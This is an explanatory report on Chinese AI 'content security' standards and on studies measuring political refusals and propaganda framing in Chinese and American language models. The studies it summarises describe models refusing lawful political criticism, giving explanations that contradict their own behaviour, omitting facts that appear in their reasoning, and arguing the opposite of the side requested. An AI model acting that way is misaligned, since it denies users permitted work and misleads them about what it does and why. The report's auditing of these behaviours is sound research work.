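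The Chinese terms for national security, food safety and AI safety all contain the word *anquan*. Regulators treat forbidden output as a hazard of this kind under the category of content security (*neirong anquan*). A list of *anquan* risks can therefore include subversion alongside defamation and bad medical advice without seeming to change the subject. A single pass rate covers all 31 risks, so if a company reports that its model is 95 percent "safe" by this measure, a foreign customer cannot tell whether the figure reflects good medical answers, silence about Tiananmen or both.

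Political content is on the Chinese list because regulators put it there, not because Chinese uses one word for safety and security. The shared word only makes the political content less noticeable. Portuguese and Russian also use one word for both, and in Brazil that has no bearing on political speech. English-speaking companies, too, put hate speech and self-harm under "safety". The Chinese list differs in what it protects, such as "national image", which is not among the grounds on which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a government to restrict expression.

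### The study HRIC relied on

HRIC took its account of these rules from a July 2026 study by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group. HRIC had evidently summarized it in its weekly brief of 14 July, under the title *Authoritarian Innovation*. The researchers reviewed publicly available Chinese policy documents, laws, administrative measures, national and industry standards, and company materials from 2013 to 2026. HRIC does not name the individual standards or say how the researchers chose or coded them.

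HRIC cited findings that political requirements had increasingly become part of the technical standards, and that control had moved "upstream". Social media censors mostly deal with text after someone has written it, whereas the newer controls start earlier, with training data and annotation, and continue through the model's behaviour, application testing and the tracing of finished content.

The national standard GB/T 45654 supports much of this, with rules for sampling data, training annotators and testing the model. Earlier regulations moved in the same direction, first covering the recommendation of existing content and then the generation of new content. Not every change has tightened control, though. TC260-003 required services built on another company's model to use one registered with the authorities, but that clause was removed in 2024 during the drafting of GB/T 45654.

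HRIC's summary describes any content that departs from the Party's narrative as a "content safety risk". The standard's wording is narrower and refers to incitement, separatism, harm to the national image and the like. The summary may still describe practice accurately, because those phrases are vague enough for an official to apply them to almost any dissent. But a study of documents shows only what regulators demand, so evidence of what companies build has to come from tests of the models.

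### Fraud, children and loss of control

Most of the 31 risks are unrelated to the Party. Companies need consent to train on personal information, and users must be able to opt out of having their conversations used for training in four clicks or fewer. Services suitable for minors must let guardians limit how long the minors use them. Companies must also check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a system misbehave. European privacy regulators would recognize many of these requirements.

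China later extended this side of its regulation with a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. Labels can help people recognize fake voices and videos, which are common tools of fraud. They can also help the authorities trace where a text came from, and the study HRIC cites counts content tracing among the political controls.

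The CAC released rules for human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, the day before governments signed the WAICO agreement. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, such as AI companions. People outside China also worry about users growing attached to chatbots.

TC260-003 told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware or help create biological and chemical weapons, but gave no further detail. The final national standard dropped the passage, and none of its 31 risks concerns loss of control. Concern about extreme risks has grown elsewhere. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that some experts at CnAISDA, a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, seemed genuinely worried about catastrophe. It read a speech by Xi as a sign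 that they might be influencing the leadership and preparing the way for regulation.

Legislation may follow, since the Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for better AI laws and ethical standards, as a CAC official noted in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

Other countries that look to Chinese practice, including members of WAICO, could easily remove the political part of the standard. A government could delete the first group of risks, or replace it with its own list of forbidden subjects, and keep the sampling, question banks and pass rates, which work the same way with any list.

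## What tests of Chinese models show

HRIC tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a few prompts. The model avoided requests to assess Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party and a question about the events of 4 June 1989, and suggested a different subject. When asked about Donald Trump, it answered directly and in detail. HRIC wrote that the contrast shows the Party's influence over Chinese models.

The Trump question was a useful check because it makes it less likely that the model simply avoids judging politicians. But HRIC does not report how many times it asked each question, in which language, or whether it used Moonshot's app or the downloaded weights, any of which can change the answer. The suggestion to change the subject could have come from the model or from a filter on Moonshot's service. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes how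 Baidu's Ernie Bot answered certain prompts with a fixed message proposing a new topic, then erased the conversation from the chat history. That looks like a filter on a hosted service. If Kimi's reply came from a similar filter, HRIC learned how Moonshot runs its own service but not how the model behaves elsewhere.

Small tests can also mislead. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, screened 46 models for censorship of questions about China, comparing them with matching questions about events elsewhere, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, that the models would answer. The problem looked widespread with eight prompts per condition, but with 32 it was limited to a small number of Chinese models. HRIC's result is still plausible because much larger studies have found the same behaviour in other Chinese models.

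### How often Chinese models refuse

In a study published in PNAS Nexus in 2026, Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

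When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Pan and Xu counted only short replies containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot", so these figures exclude longer evasions.

Pan and Xu checked two possible causes of the gap other than regulation. Chinese models learn from Chinese text, which censors have already filtered, and some Chinese companies may have had weaker technology. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, including some about regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss openly, the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed sharply. Weaker technology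 would have affected the answers to those questions too.

ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models, and it was the only one tested in a version released before the 2023 regulation took effect. The regulation may have changed how companies trained their models, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

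In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political request, changing only whether it was set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution about protests would not explain this difference, because it would affect all three settings equally.

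The Chinese models also refused requests to help organize people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research similarly found that censors on Chinese social media often left criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to organize. The models were less selective, and also refused some requests for criticism that involved no organizing. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is cheaper for companies to refuse too much than to work out what the state would tolerate.

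They also found that the overall gap between Chinese and American models depended heavily on which models they included. Rankings of models by refusal rate are therefore weaker evidence than a change in one model's behaviour when only the country in the question changes.

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a US think tank at Vanderbilt University, provides such a ranking. In August and September 2025 it sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts in English to each of eight models. It asked for arguments in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post in the other 40. Most of the example topics had nothing to do with China. These included colonialism, transgender athletes and the prosecution of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro. The table gives the share of prompts that each model accepted.

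| Model | Developer | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba, China | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic, US | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek, China | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google, US | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| Llama 4 | Meta, US | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Mistral AI, France | 100% | 93% | 95% |
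| Grok 4 | xAI, US | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DeepSeek accepted as many prompts as GPT-5 and more than Claude, so the overall acceptance rate does not distinguish Chinese models from American ones, but the subjects they refused do. Only the two Chinese models refused any requests for arguments, and all those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs or Xi's concentration of power. The percentages correspond to six refusals by Qwen and five by DeepSeek. The Future of Free Speech sent each prompt only once, so a difference of one or two refusals means little. Unlike Pan and Xu, it also counted answers that contradicted the request as refusals.

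Some refusals have causes other than censorship. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked models about political figures from different regions and found that the Chinese models refused more often when the figure was Chinese. But DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked in Arabic, which Chinese political rules do not obviously explain. Some replies counted as refusals only because the model did not recognize the person.

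### Leaving facts out and repeating the official line

A model asked about 4 June 1989 can decline to answer, describe students gathering in Tiananmen Square but leave out the army, or state as fact that the government acted to preserve stability. The same model may respond in all three ways, depending on the subject and the language.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) tested models by showing them photographs. For *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues collected 160 images on 12 sensitive topics, including Tiananmen, Tibet and the Hong Kong protests, along with sets of less sensitive images for comparison. They asked four Chinese models, as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe each picture and explain its likely meaning. They ran every test three times, in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong).

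For the Tiananmen photographs, the Chinese models consistently avoided words such as "crackdown", "reform" and even "Beijing", which the American models were more likely to use. Qwen, Ernie and GLM tended to present the crackdown as necessary for stability. Ernie's English description of a 2009 Falun Gong protest in London mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the religious group, but its description in simplified Chinese called the group a danger to public safety and urged the user to resist the infiltration of cults.

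ASPI's word counts show that the models differ, but not always why. ASPI could not tell whether DeepSeek's image model was withholding information or was too weak to understand the pictures. GPT-5 also used a good deal of cautious language, and described a portrait of China's former president Hu Jintao only as a man in formal dress, perhaps because of a privacy rule. Before asking the question, ASPI told each model its name and developer, which may have made the Chinese models more cautious than in ordinary use.

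Some evidence suggests that models leave out facts they have already retrieved. Several systems write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers and found sensitive facts in the reasoning that were missing from the answers, so a user who read only the answers would not see them. ASPI also found reasoning that referred to content guidelines.

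Pan and Xu measured distortion by counting answers that missed every key point. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, against 6 to 10 percent for the American models, although two of the Chinese models did no worse than the American ones. One Chinese model described internet censorship as lawful management that creates a clean online space, without mentioning the Great Firewall. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The description of censorship follows the Chinese government's wording, but the invented biography could be an ordinary error by a model that had learned little about Liu.

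The official line also appears in answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes an April 2026 test of four Chinese models. The test covered 40 topics, from cuisine to surveillance, for each of 36 countries, ranging from close partners of China to rivals, with Taiwan treated separately. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to China's peaceful development under the Party's leadership. The next table shows how often material about China replaced much or all of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

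| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

The subject of the question mattered more than the country's relations with China. A student who asked Kimi how Kenya treats its political opposition could receive a statement of Chinese policy, even though the Party has no obvious interest in censoring that question. CEIAS suggests that companies train their models to recognize sensitive topics and respond with approved language, and that the models then apply this training too broadly. Questions about Taiwan triggered such responses most often. When asked about Taiwanese food, Qwen first explained that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

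CEIAS asked each model every question once in each language, and another AI model, Claude, scored the answers. Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did, so the rates in the table may be too high. The large increase in Mandarin is harder to dismiss because the same judge scored both languages.

A falling refusal rate can mislead, as Frank's results show. Across three generations of one model family, apparently Alibaba's Qwen, refusals fell from 25 percent to zero, while the score for steering users towards the Party's account rose to its maximum. A single AI judge assigned that score, so it is better for comparing models than for measuring any one of them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images.

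Users can easily miss this change. When a model refuses to answer, they know that something is missing and can look for it elsewhere. They can notice an omission only if they already know the missing fact. An official claim is even harder to spot, because the model states it as fluently and confidently as it states undisputed facts. Pan and Xu point out that well-informed people often ask about censored subjects just to test a model, while people who know little about them rely on the answer. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that even a visible refusal can be hard to interpret when models decline in different ways.

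Models from outside China also change what users ask for without telling them. For *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) turned American news headlines into opinion questions and asked four models to argue each side. None refused, but when asked for a social media post arguing "no", DeepSeek and GPT-4o each argued "yes" 22 percent of the time. They did this on different subjects. GPT-4o was reluctant to argue against free speech, while DeepSeek, asked for a post accusing China of destabilizing the Middle East, wrote that China respects international law.

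### What remains after a download

ASPI tested Qwen and GLM through different companies' servers, which helps to separate filtering from trained behaviour. Through Alibaba's international cloud service, Qwen responded to fewer than 30 percent of the sensitive images. ASPI received error messages that either the user's input or the model's output might contain inappropriate content, so a filter was apparently checking both. The filter was also crude, since Qwen failed to respond to 15 percent of a comparison set made up mostly of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

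When hosted by an American company, Qwen responded to all the comparison images and to 98 percent of the sensitive ones in English. In Chinese, it responded to 80 percent of the sensitive images when the question used simplified characters and 65 percent when it used traditional ones. Nearly all the remaining failures were refusals generated by the model itself, which suggests it had learned them in training. On several topics, GLM went from responding to few or none of the images to responding to almost all of them. Most of the refusals in this test therefore came from the original hosted service and would not occur if the weights were run elsewhere.

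Both models answered more often on the American servers, but they still left out sensitive terms and used official wording. A government office that downloaded Qwen to avoid Alibaba's filter would probably get far more answers, but some would still repeat Beijing's account, and the office would see fewer warnings that anything was wrong.

Trained behaviour can vary greatly between models from the same company, as it does at DeepSeek. For *R1dacted* (2025), researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines rather than through the company's app, and still found censorship. They then tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that had contributed to R1's training, on the 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. V3 censored about 13 percent of them. A lower rate was partly to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the prompts for their effect on R1. Even so, a country that adopted V3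 would have had a model that openly refused much less often than R1.

Another test of R1 appears to conflict with this finding. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and found that R1 differed clearly from a group of mostly Western models, but that the version hosted by Amazon's cloud business did not. If censorship is part of R1's weights, it should have appeared in Amazon's version too. Amazon may have used different settings or a modified version, or the audit's measure of difference may have missed what *R1dacted* counted. How R1 behaves away from DeepSeek's servers is therefore less certain than either result suggests.

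Researchers have also looked for the trained behaviour inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal pattern in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and links it to alignment with the Chinese government. The researchers tested the pattern's influence by strengthening and weakening it while asking the models neutral questions about subjects such as Tibet and press freedom.

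Frank removed a pattern associated with political sensitivity from four small models, three of them Chinese. Three of the four then gave accurate answers, so they had evidently learned the facts and been trained when to withhold them. The fourth often described the wrong event in place of the censored one. Editing a model this way requires its weights and some expertise. A company that relies on DeepSeek's app cannot do it, and a small ministry that downloads a model may not have anyone who can.

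Developers can also train a new model on answers written by a Chinese model, a process called distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the model CTGT trained on its output answered that evidence showed the state had held people in them. Across 152 pairs of questions, CTGT found that the new model had not inherited the censorship.

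The experiment covered one pair of models. CTGT sells distilled models to businesses, although it says those do not use Chinese models. CTGT also designed the new model with financial reasoning in mind. If most of the training answers were about finance, they would have contained few examples of political censorship to copy, and training on DeepSeek's political answers might have produced a different result.

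How much censorship remains in an open-weight model therefore depends largely on whether the next developer changes its trained behaviour. Pan and Xu warn that businesses outside China could unknowingly pass the censorship on to their customers. It may also affect products unrelated to politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

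### Tests of newer models

Companies replace models faster than researchers can publish results about them. Pan and Xu drew up their questions in June 2023, and three of their four Chinese models date from that year. ASPI and The Future of Free Speech tested 2025 models that newer versions have since replaced. The more recent tests suggest that the behaviour has continued but now depends more on language.

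CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, in November 2025. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party talking points in the test, level with the most censored Chinese model CAISI had examined. It agreed with 7 percent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. Someone using the model in Spanish or Arabic might therefore see little of the censorship that a Chinese speaker would.

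CEIAS's later test of Kimi K2.5 is less reassuring about English, since 41 percent of the English answers on the most sensitive topics shifted to material about China. The two figures measure different things, because CAISI looked for specific Party claims, while CEIAS looked for answers that drifted away from the country in the question. CEIAS also reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. Those companies may add their own instructions, so CEIAS warns that the results may not hold for the downloaded weights.

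No comparable test of Kimi K3 seems to have been published. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed the model in July 2026, but they tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. K3 is an open-weight model, so other researchers could run such a test by putting HRIC's questions to both Moonshot's app and the downloaded weights, repeatedly and in several languages.

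## Political refusals in models made outside China

American models also refuse some requests to criticize governments, and several refuse more often when the government punishes its critics. The main evidence is a study that the Oversight Board published on 16 July 2026, the day governments signed the WAICO agreement. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) used the study to argue that AI systems can absorb restrictions from their surroundings "even without explicit government control". A study published in Nature in May, which HRIC did not cite, tests that idea more directly.

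### How the Oversight Board tested the models

The Board put seven requests to ten models in March 2026. Two asked for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a limerick. Three asked for yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. The other two asked for an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

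The Board chose four targets in each of ten jurisdictions: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board made each request five times, for a total of 14,000, and received 13,524 responses. The rest failed for technical reasons.

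Eight of the models came from the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and two came from DeepSeek. The Board wrote every request in English and sent it from an internet address in Australia. It used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the optional safety filters turned off, so the results describe the underlying models, not the companies' own chatbots.

An AI classifier then sorted the responses into refusals and fulfilled requests. It agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample. The Board defined refusal broadly, to include a flyer that praised its target or an opinion that gave both sides without answering yes or no.

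### Flyers and limericks

The models refused 34 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14 percent of those about the permissive ones, so the odds of a refusal were about three times as high for the restrictive group. After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated the ratio at 8.6. The adjusted figure is higher partly because models that refuse almost everything or almost nothing shrink the difference in the totals. It is imprecise because there were only ten jurisdictions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.8 to 27.

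*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that models refused 45 percent of requests to criticize China's authorities. The New Humanitarian reported that China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia had the highest refusal rates. Taiwan came fifth, ahead of Turkey, even though Taiwan protects political speech and Turkey prosecutes it.

The average also hides large differences between models. The table shows eight of the ten.

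| Model | Developer | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic, US | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, US | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, US | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI, US | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google, US | 0% | 0% |
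| Grok 4 Fast | xAI, US | 0% | 0% |

"Claude Sonnet 4" is the Board's shorthand for version 4.5. A second Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, often refused requests about every country, including nearly half of those about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

DeepSeek's models were not unusual on this measure, and excluding them would hardly change the gap. The averages would be about 34 percent for the restrictive group and 16 percent for the permissive one. The gap was also avoidable, since Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick, whoever the target was.

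Much of the Taiwan result came from Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive jurisdictions. DeepSeek-V3 may have behaved similarly. The Gemini and DeepSeek labels in the Board's Taiwan table appear to be swapped, because the figures match the text only if those rows are switched. If so, DeepSeek-V3 refused 25 percent of requests about Taiwan and under 3 percent about the other four jurisdictions. Taiwanese law cannot explain these refusals. The models may have learned to treat anything connected with the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive.

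The next table breaks the pattern down by leader. It gives the number of protest flyers that three American models refused to write, out of five requests for each leader.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
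| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and Llama both refused all five flyers against Cambodia's king, Norodom Sihamoni. Almost all of Gemini's refusals about the Thai and Cambodian kings mentioned laws against insulting the monarchy. But both models wrote every flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, so restrictive laws in a leader's country do not alone explain the refusals.

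The models' explanations often contradicted their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to produce a flyer about Xi, saying it could not criticize him "or any other political leader" in a protest, yet it produced all the flyers against Trump and Charles. The Board warns that a model's account of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused. A user who sees only one such reply cannot tell that the model does not apply its stated rule to every leader.

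### Opinions about governments

The gap disappeared when the Board asked for opinions, with the models declining 41 percent of requests for both groups of jurisdictions. They also refused 94 percent of requests involving violence for the permissive group and 92 percent for the restrictive one. A model that avoids taking political sides will decline to judge Trump as readily as Xi. The Board suggests that how often a model gives opinions depends largely on its developers' choices.

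When models did answer, they were more likely to advise users to support the permissive governments, but also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The models' written reasoning helps explain this apparent contradiction. It mentioned risk in 133 of the 232 cases where a model advised against protesting in a restrictive jurisdiction, compared with 18 of 145 cases for the permissive group. The advice against protesting therefore often reflected danger to the protester at least as much as approval of the government.

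DeepSeek differed from its American competitors more clearly on the opinion questions than on the flyers. American models might refuse to write a flyer against Xi, but their answers rarely endorsed him. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers about the Chinese authorities supported them, as did 84 percent of DeepSeek-R1's 56 answers. The share was 3 percent of 31 answers for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 percent of 60 for Grok 4 Fast, though Grok's answers about Chile were almost as negative.

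### Limits of the study and the companies' silence

The Board says it cannot determine why the models behaved as they did. It lists training data, later adjustments to the models, deliberate restrictions and combinations of these as possible causes. Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

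The wording of the flyer request suggests another explanation for the refusals, because it said there was a protest in the country concerned and did not say that the user was in Australia. A model could reasonably have assumed that someone in Beijing or Riyadh meant to hand out the flyer and might go to prison for it. The Board illustrates its concern with demonstrators in Brisbane who want to criticize China or Saudi Arabia, but it did not test that request. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which is consistent with both concern about danger to protesters and reluctance to help people organize. A follow-up test could place the protest in Brisbane.

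The Board also used only two requests for critical material, and it picked the ten jurisdictions deliberately. The restrictive countries differ from the permissive ones in more than their speech laws, so the study cannot isolate the effect of those laws. The Board tested the models only in English and did not try to measure how a user's location changes the answers. The companies have since released newer models, and the Board cautions that its findings may not apply to other versions.

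The Board has an interest in the subject. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust that Meta does not control, and the Board says the company had no role in the research. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, the Board has suggested that AI companies could benefit from its expertise, but only Meta has publicly shown interest in working with it. Finding a human-rights problem in these companies' products helps the Board argue that they need its expertise. This interest does not make the counts wrong, and others can repeat the test because the Board published its prompts.

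The Associated Press asked several of the companies about the study and received no immediate replies, Tang (2026) reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. A month later, Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*. The Board had asked companies to disclose government requests that affect what models say, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. Without such disclosures, outsiders can't tell whether a refusal is deliberate policy or a side effect of training.

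### Chinese state media in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues examine one possible cause in their Nature study, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They argue that governments already influence chatbots by controlling the news the models learn from. They combined six studies because outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models.

Waight and colleagues first searched CulturaX, a large public collection of web text used to train models, for five-word sequences that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents. That was only 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese documents, but about 41 times the rate for Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent in some cases. Official material would therefore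 make up far more of a model's training text about the Party than the overall percentage suggests.

Waight and colleagues then tested whether commercial models had learned from such text. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models supplied the expected second half 3 to 10 percent of the time. The models completed ordinary Chinese web text no more often than that. This suggests that the companies had not removed state media from their training data, but it does not show how much they used.

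The researchers then tested whether the material changes a model's answers by training Llama 2 further on state-coordinated articles. Llama 2 is an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese state media. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. The original model described China as an autocracy. After 64,000 documents, according to Osmonbekov, the retrained model described it as democratic and used the Party's concept of "people's democracy". The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

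This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of finished chatbots, because the researchers changed the training text themselves. But it probably exaggerates the size of the effect. The researchers explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that models respond more strongly to text they have seen recently. A commercial model is trained on state media mixed with vast amounts of other material, then goes through further training that can strengthen or weaken what it has learned.

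To test commercial models, the researchers put the same political questions to each one in Chinese and English and compared how favourable the answers were to China's leaders and institutions. If language made no difference, the Chinese answer should be more favourable about half the time. Osmonbekov reports that it was more favourable 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Nine human raters, who did not know which language an answer came from, chose the Chinese one as more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The difference can be one of tone. Tang reports that ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

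In the last study, which covered 37 countries, Waight and colleagues found that the less free a country's press was, the more models tended to give answers favourable to its rulers in its main language, compared with English. This result is a correlation. Most of the models in the published paper are no longer in service, but Good Authority reports that the findings held when the researchers repeated the work with newer ones, including GPT-5.5.

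The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence the models. China's censors were controlling what Chinese readers saw, and the effect on American chatbots appears to have been a by-product. The researchers expect governments to try to influence models deliberately in future, if they are not already doing so.

### Training data or later training

Other studies also found that models answer with more official framing when questioned in Chinese, whoever made the model. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all 11 models tested, Chinese and foreign, were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. It describes this as an association, not a proven effect of training data. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* reports that state-aligned framing rose from about 6 percent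 of answers in English to 16 percent in Chinese, while refusals fell slightly. The increase was similar across model families.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach a different conclusion about the cause. They compared two versions of each of seven small open-weight models, one trained only to predict text and one that its developer had trained further to answer users. They described invented clashes between two countries to the models, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. In English, the text-prediction version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for or against China, while the version trained further favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

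Developers' later training made all three Western models less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese models more favourable, although only Qwen's responses ended up clearly pro-China. Switching the language from English to Chinese made five of the seven models more favourable to China, but Bladon and Bent could not distinguish that pattern from chance.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A model may learn the official description of the Party's institutions from Chinese news, and a company may separately teach the model, intentionally or not, to favour one country in a dispute. Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where the preferences of Chinese companies are probably strongest. They also acknowledge that the early versions may have preferences their test missed. Their results still show that a company's own training can outweigh what a model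 learned from the web, which makes developers responsible for more of the outcome than the Nature study alone would suggest.

Neither account fully explains the Oversight Board's flyer results. The Board asked in English, where Chinese state media should have less influence, and it measured refusals, whereas the Nature study measured how favourable answers were. English-language reporting might contribute to the refusals. Newspapers and human-rights groups have written a great deal about people imprisoned for insulting the Thai king or protesting in China, and a model trained on that coverage could come to treat criticism of these governments as dangerous, though no one appears to have tested this.

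### Consequences for the criticism of WAICO

HRIC quoted the Board's figures correctly but used them to illustrate a cause that the Board had said it could not establish. The Nature study would have supported the point better. Together, the two studies give HRIC good grounds for saying that a state's restrictions on speech can affect users abroad even if the state gives no order to any foreign company.

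WAICO can't have caused any of this behaviour, because the Board ran its tests four months before the signing and the Nature paper covered even older models. A country that stayed out of WAICO and bought only American AI would still be exposed to it. If models become more deferential to Beijing over the next few years, critics will need to separate any influence of WAICO from the existing trend.

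Other countries are also sources of this influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in the text used to train language models. Good Authority cites Vietnam, a WAICO member, as one example of a country where media control reduces criticism in training data. Someone who asks an American chatbot about Vietnamese politics in Vietnamese may therefore get an answer shaped by Vietnam's censors.

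Some of the Board's evidence comes closer to HRIC's fear about safety rules. Llama 4 Maverick refused to criticize Cambodia's king on the grounds that such content could be "risky and potentially harmful". Claude Opus 4 responded that a flyer against the Chinese government might put people at risk or inflame tensions. Both American products described political criticism as a safety problem, although no Chinese standard required them to. These explanations may not reveal the real cause, but they could make it seem normal to users for an AI system to treat dissent as a hazard.

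Companies outside China are much freer to change this behaviour, however. Google offered one model that refused nearly a third of the critical requests about restrictive countries and another that refused none, and the Board could publicly urge it to explain the difference. Under China's registration rules, a company that serves the public there does not have that freedom.

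## Surveillance, internet filtering and their export

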